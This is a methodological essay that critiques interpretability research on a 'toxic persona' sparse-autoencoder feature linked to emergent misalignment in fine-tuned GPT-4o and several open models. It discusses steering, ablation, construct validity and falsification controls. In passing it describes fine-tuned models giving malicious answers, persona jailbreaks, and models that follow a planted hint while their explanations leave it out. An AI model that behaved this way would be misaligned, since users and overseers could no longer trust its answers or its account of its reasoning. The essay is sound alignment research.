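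The SAE had 2.1 million features, with 64 active per token. The team trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before chat training, then applied it to the chat model before and after each fine-tuning. They ranked features by the rise in average activation on the 44 questions,

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

averaged over nine misaligned models. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

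The team then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that raised misalignment most. For each of these, they found the highest steering strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. The toxic persona feature had the tenth-largest rise in activation but the strongest steering effect. Several of the other nine have labels related to sarcasm.

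Several kinds of evidence support the label "toxic persona". The web texts that activate the feature most are usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, the feature is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. It responds especially to jailbreaks that give the model a transgressive character to play, and its peak activation separated these from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The words it promotes include "killing" and "executions", and GPT-4o steered with it writes like a comically evil character. But one of the three web texts printed as examples is a newspaper report on an award for sexist remarks, which quotes offensive speech without presenting a single character.

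### Steering and detection

Adding the toxic persona feature's direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Steering with this feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned model.

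Steering by subtracting a feature's direction is different from ablating the feature. If the feature's activation is 2 on one token and 0 on the next, ablation removes 2 from the first and nothing from the second, but steering at −10 subtracts 10 from both. The model may behave better because steering pushed it far in the opposite direction, rather than because it lost something it was relying on.

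Wang and colleagues also asked why training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. When they steered the original model with it, the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset became easier for the model to predict, and nearly all the sets of correct answers became harder. Strengthening the feature could therefore reduce the model's loss during training on bad advice. This makes the proposed explanation more plausible, although the paper describes the mechanism as unclear.

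Used for detection, the rise in the feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The team had picked the feature partly for its rise in nine of those misaligned models, which makes the result less impressive. The activation averages may also include the models' own answers, in which case the feature could be responding to malicious text in them. A further experiment makes this less likely, because when only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active but the misalignment score was still zero.

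In the 5% result, the feature detected a small amount of bad data, which is useful to know but is not a forecast of misalignment. OpenAI presents the result as a possible early warning, but the study does not show that the 5% model later became misaligned. Each mixture of good and bad data produced a separate model, and misalignment became more common only in models trained on more bad data, starting at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

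The toxic persona feature's activity also did not always match the model's behaviour. Retraining the insecure-code model on correct health advice cut its misalignment score to 0.5%, but the feature's activity did not return to its original level. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written answers gave some malicious replies, mostly alongside incoherent ones, while the feature showed little activity.

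### What later studies added

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation had fallen. The one that fell most is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning it up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, which no other feature achieved. The toxic persona feature is therefore one of several ways to control emergent misalignment, and it is not the most effective way to suppress it.

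Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, pointed out that the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They instead estimated how much each feature contributed to a given answer:

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\bar{x}$ its average over many prompts, $d_i$ the decoder direction, and $g$ the gradient, which measures how small changes in $x$ affect the loss for that answer. The estimate is high when a direction is more present than usual and makes the answer more likely. This comes closer than steering to showing that the model uses the direction, because it concerns activity that actually occurred, though it only approximates ablation.

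A later analysis compared misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and took the 100 features with the largest difference in $\delta_i$. More of these could steer misalignment than of the 100 features whose activation rose most. The original search may therefore have missed some of the most important features.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They hand-picked 126 features that had shifted after training and had labels about jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes. Of these, 25 produced misalignment without too much incoherence. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

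As a control, they steered with 50 features per model, drawn at random from those that had shifted most. In the three models with reported figures, these features produced misaligned answers at an average best rate of 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones. The labels therefore helped to predict which features would have an effect. The comparison slightly favours the hand-picked features, because the team tried extra strengths on promising ones. It also leaves out Gemma 3, where steering worked best.

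Vetter and colleagues also found that a rise in a feature was not enough to cause misalignment. They fine-tuned models on the 1,000 web documents that most activated a given feature, and the feature rose in 21 of 23 cases. In the three cases where they tested behaviour, the human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced it at a rate of up to 10.8%.

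### An audit of the claims

The table takes the results of Wang and colleagues one at a time. The last column gives wording that the evidence supports.

| Result | Grade reached | Assumption needed to go further | Was it tested? | Wording for a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is most active on toxic speech and persona jailbreaks | Detection | It responds to a character, not to offensive content in general | Partly, against other jailbreaks | "The feature is more active on persona jailbreaks than on other jailbreaks." |
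| Its rise separates misaligned models from aligned ones | Detection, of a kind of model instead of a concept in text | The same holds for other kinds of training | Partly, with mixed results | "The feature rose in every misaligned model in OpenAI's comparison." |
| Adding its direction makes GPT-4o malicious | Causal effect, short of use | It has this effect at ordinary strength | No | "Adding the feature's direction produces malicious answers." |
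| Subtracting its direction reduces misalignment | Partial support for use | Ablating the feature would do the same | No | "Subtracting the feature's direction makes fine-tuned models less misaligned." |
| Adding its direction makes bad advice easier to predict | Causal effect, short of use | Training raised the feature for this reason | No | "Training on bad advice could benefit from strengthening the feature." |
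| Steered answers resemble an evil character | Causal effect, short of possession | The feature stands for a character with stable traits | No | "OpenAI labelled the feature 'toxic persona'." |

OpenAI's summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), includes the line "A misaligned persona feature controls emergent misalignment." This is too strong because it suggests that one feature is solely responsible and treats the label as established. A better version is: "In GPT-4o, adding the direction of a feature labelled 'toxic persona' produced malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced them in models fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. Several other features had similar effects."

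A summary should say that the feature is more active in the misaligned models, and that changing the activations along its direction changes how often the models give malicious answers. Calling the feature "merely correlated with misalignment" is too cautious because it leaves out the steering experiments.

### Four kinds of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of error that can affect a study like this. Estimation error is variation due to the particular data, random seed or settings, including the effect of running many tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. Non-identifiability is another name for underdetermination. The fourth error is a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim.

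The paper makes two of these precise by treating an explanation $e$ as something that predicts answers to questions about the model, such as what the model would do without a certain feature. If $q(M)$ is the true answer for model $M$, $e(q)$ is the predicted answer and $D$ measures the difference, the average error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(q(M),\, e(q)\big)\big].$$

An explanation is misspecified if the lowest achievable $L$ is still high, and the problem is non-identifiable if several explanations share the lowest value.

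All four errors could affect the toxic persona study:

- **Estimation error.** The team tested 1,000 features and kept the best. If none had any effect and each measurement had random noise of one percentage point, the highest of the 1,000 would still come out at about 3.2 points. That could make a weak feature look useful, but it could not produce an effect like the 62% in Gemma 3.
- **Misspecification.** An explanation limited to one feature fits poorly, because no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's mix of misbehaviour.
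- **Non-identifiability.** "An evil character" and "offensive content" both predict that jailbreaks will activate the feature and that steering will produce malicious answers. More jailbreaks won't separate them, but a question on which they disagree might, such as how the feature responds to neutral reporting of offensive remarks.
- **Mismatch.** The team measured the effect of adding or subtracting a fixed vector. A claim that the fine-tuned models rely on the feature is about something else.

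More data and corrections for multiple tests reduce estimation error, but they can't show which of several equally well-supported explanations is correct. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit instead of choosing one. A summary could label the feature "responds to toxic characters, offensive content or both".

### Construct validity

Psychologists face a similar problem, which they call construct validity, when they ask whether a test of reasoning measures reasoning or only, say, vocabulary. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of it. On Borsboom's causal account, the thing being measured must exist and cause the scores. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence justifies how people interpret and use the scores. For Cronbach and Meehl, a concept gets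 its meaning from its expected relations to other concepts and to observations. They call these relations a nomological network, and a test is valid if its scores fit them.

Freiesleben prefers the network account for language model benchmarks because it doesn't require a capability to exist as a separate thing inside the model. The causal account has more appeal for features, since researchers can intervene on them. But even when a feature has a clear causal effect, researchers need a network of expectations to show that they have named it correctly.

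Part of that network is convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same thing, and the toxic persona has some. Reasoning models that OpenAI rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" or similar character in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found a direction for misalignment without an SAE by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Both results support the general idea that fine-tuning can work through something like a persona. Neither result comes from measuring the GPT-4o feature itself, because the reasoning models were versions of o3-mini and Soligo and colleagues studied a third model.

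The other part is separation from neighbouring concepts, or discriminant validity. The AUC of 0.93 against other jailbreaks is good evidence of this, but the evidence for separation from provocation is weaker. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that one feature, which they labelled "provocative", was the strongest for steering towards misalignment and also towards a different fault, endorsing a user's beliefs when the model shouldn't. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. A feature that produces malicious answers may therefore stand for something broader than malice, such as extreme or over-the-top language.

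A fair test would vary the speaker's malice and the hostility of the tone separately. Researchers could measure the toxic persona feature on a villain's polite threats, a villain's insults, an angry but well-meaning campaigner's speech and a calm newspaper report of crimes. A feature for a malicious character should be active on both villain texts and much less active on the others.

### Combining several studies

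It is tempting to count the OpenAI paper, the two December posts and the four models of Vetter and colleagues as seven confirmations. (The preprint and the conference version of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* are one study, so nobody should count them twice either.) But results that share a model, a dictionary or a set of training examples can share the same mistake. If $n$ results have an average correlation of $\rho$ in their errors, they carry about as much information as

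$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With an invented correlation of 0.8, four results are worth about 1.2. Nobody knows the true correlation for feature studies, but a summary can at least list what they share.

These studies share a lot. The assistant-feature post uses the same GPT-4o dictionary and method as the original study, so it extends that study without independently confirming it. Vetter and colleagues trained all four models on the same three collections of bad advice. For Llama and Qwen, they also used SAEs from earlier work by Arditi and Chen, who had already reported three of the four successful Llama features. This overlap shows that two ways of choosing features can find the same ones in one dictionary, but not that a second dictionary would contain them.

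Results from different layers or kinds of SAE may concern different objects. The toxic persona feature is a direction in the middle layer of GPT-4o, and the harmful jailbreak persona feature is a direction in layer 31 of Gemma 3. The two vectors belong to different spaces, so we can't compare them directly, and similar labels don't make them the same variable. Studies have repeated a more general finding, that in several models some features with labels of this kind can produce misalignment. To test for a closer match, researchers could run the same texts through both models and check whether the two features rank them alike. Even within one model, a failure at layer 9 doesn't contradict a success at layer 20, because the information may not yet be in a usable form at the earlier layer.

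The percentages can't be averaged across studies either, because OpenAI used 44 questions and a strict definition of misalignment, while Vetter and colleagues used eight questions, 30 answers to each and a different grader. A summary should compare each steered model with its unsteered version and then report how many studies found a rise in misalignment.

A summary should also report failed searches, in enough detail to show how thorough they were. The summary "Persona features control misalignment in four models" leaves out most of what Vetter and colleagues tried. A fuller one would say that 101 of their 126 chosen features failed to produce coherent misalignment, that all the successes came from middle layers, and that the team did not search the other layers systematically. It would also say that the size of a feature's activation shift did not predict its steering effect, and that the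 features best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it. Without these failures, a reader might assume that any feature with a sinister label can both cause and reduce misalignment.

### Stating in advance what would count against a claim

Many of these problems are easier to avoid before an experiment than to repair in a summary. In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposed that researchers pair each step from a measurement to a mechanistic claim with a control that could defeat it. The control should resemble the real intervention as closely as possible but lack the variable in question. Only the excess effect counts:

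$$\text{excess} = \Delta(\text{real intervention}) - \Delta(\text{control}).$$

The study behind the proposal shows why the choice of control matters. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, yet their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanations used the hint.

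In the strongest case, a direction in the activations predicted the hint very well ($R^2 = 0.95$), and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh also ran a control that many studies would have skipped, fitting a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for which hint each question contained. That direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on the hint's identity.

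The proposal also requires researchers to fix the layer, the controls and the criterion for success before they look at the test data, and to analyse those data only once. They may not choose the layer because the intervention works there. They must measure the actual size of each edit, since directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. A failed test means that the model's use of the variable is "not established", because the model may use it by a route that nobody tested. A pass isn't final either. A fourth model met the criterion on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, and Eftekharizadeh reported the pass together with that problem.

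Applied to the toxic persona feature, the conditions might look like this.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The feature's rise identifies misaligned models | In new fine-tuned models, it does no better than the best feature from a search with shuffled model labels |
| Misaligned models rely on the feature | Ablating it reduces misalignment no more than ablating a control feature of similar strength |
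| The feature stands for a malicious character | It is as active on calm reports of crimes as on a villain's polite threats |

A random feature would be too weak a control for the middle row, because the toxic persona feature ranked first among 1,000 candidates. Researchers could instead run the same search on models fine-tuned on correct advice, and take the feature that best steers GPT-4o towards misalignment. That feature would also be the top candidate from a search, but nothing would link it to training on bad advice. They would then ablate each feature in the misaligned models, check that the two edits were of similar size, and compare the misalignment scores. If ablating the toxic persona feature reduced misalignment no more than ablating the control, the steering results would still hold, but anyone summing up the study would have to describe the misaligned models' reliance on the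 feature as not established.
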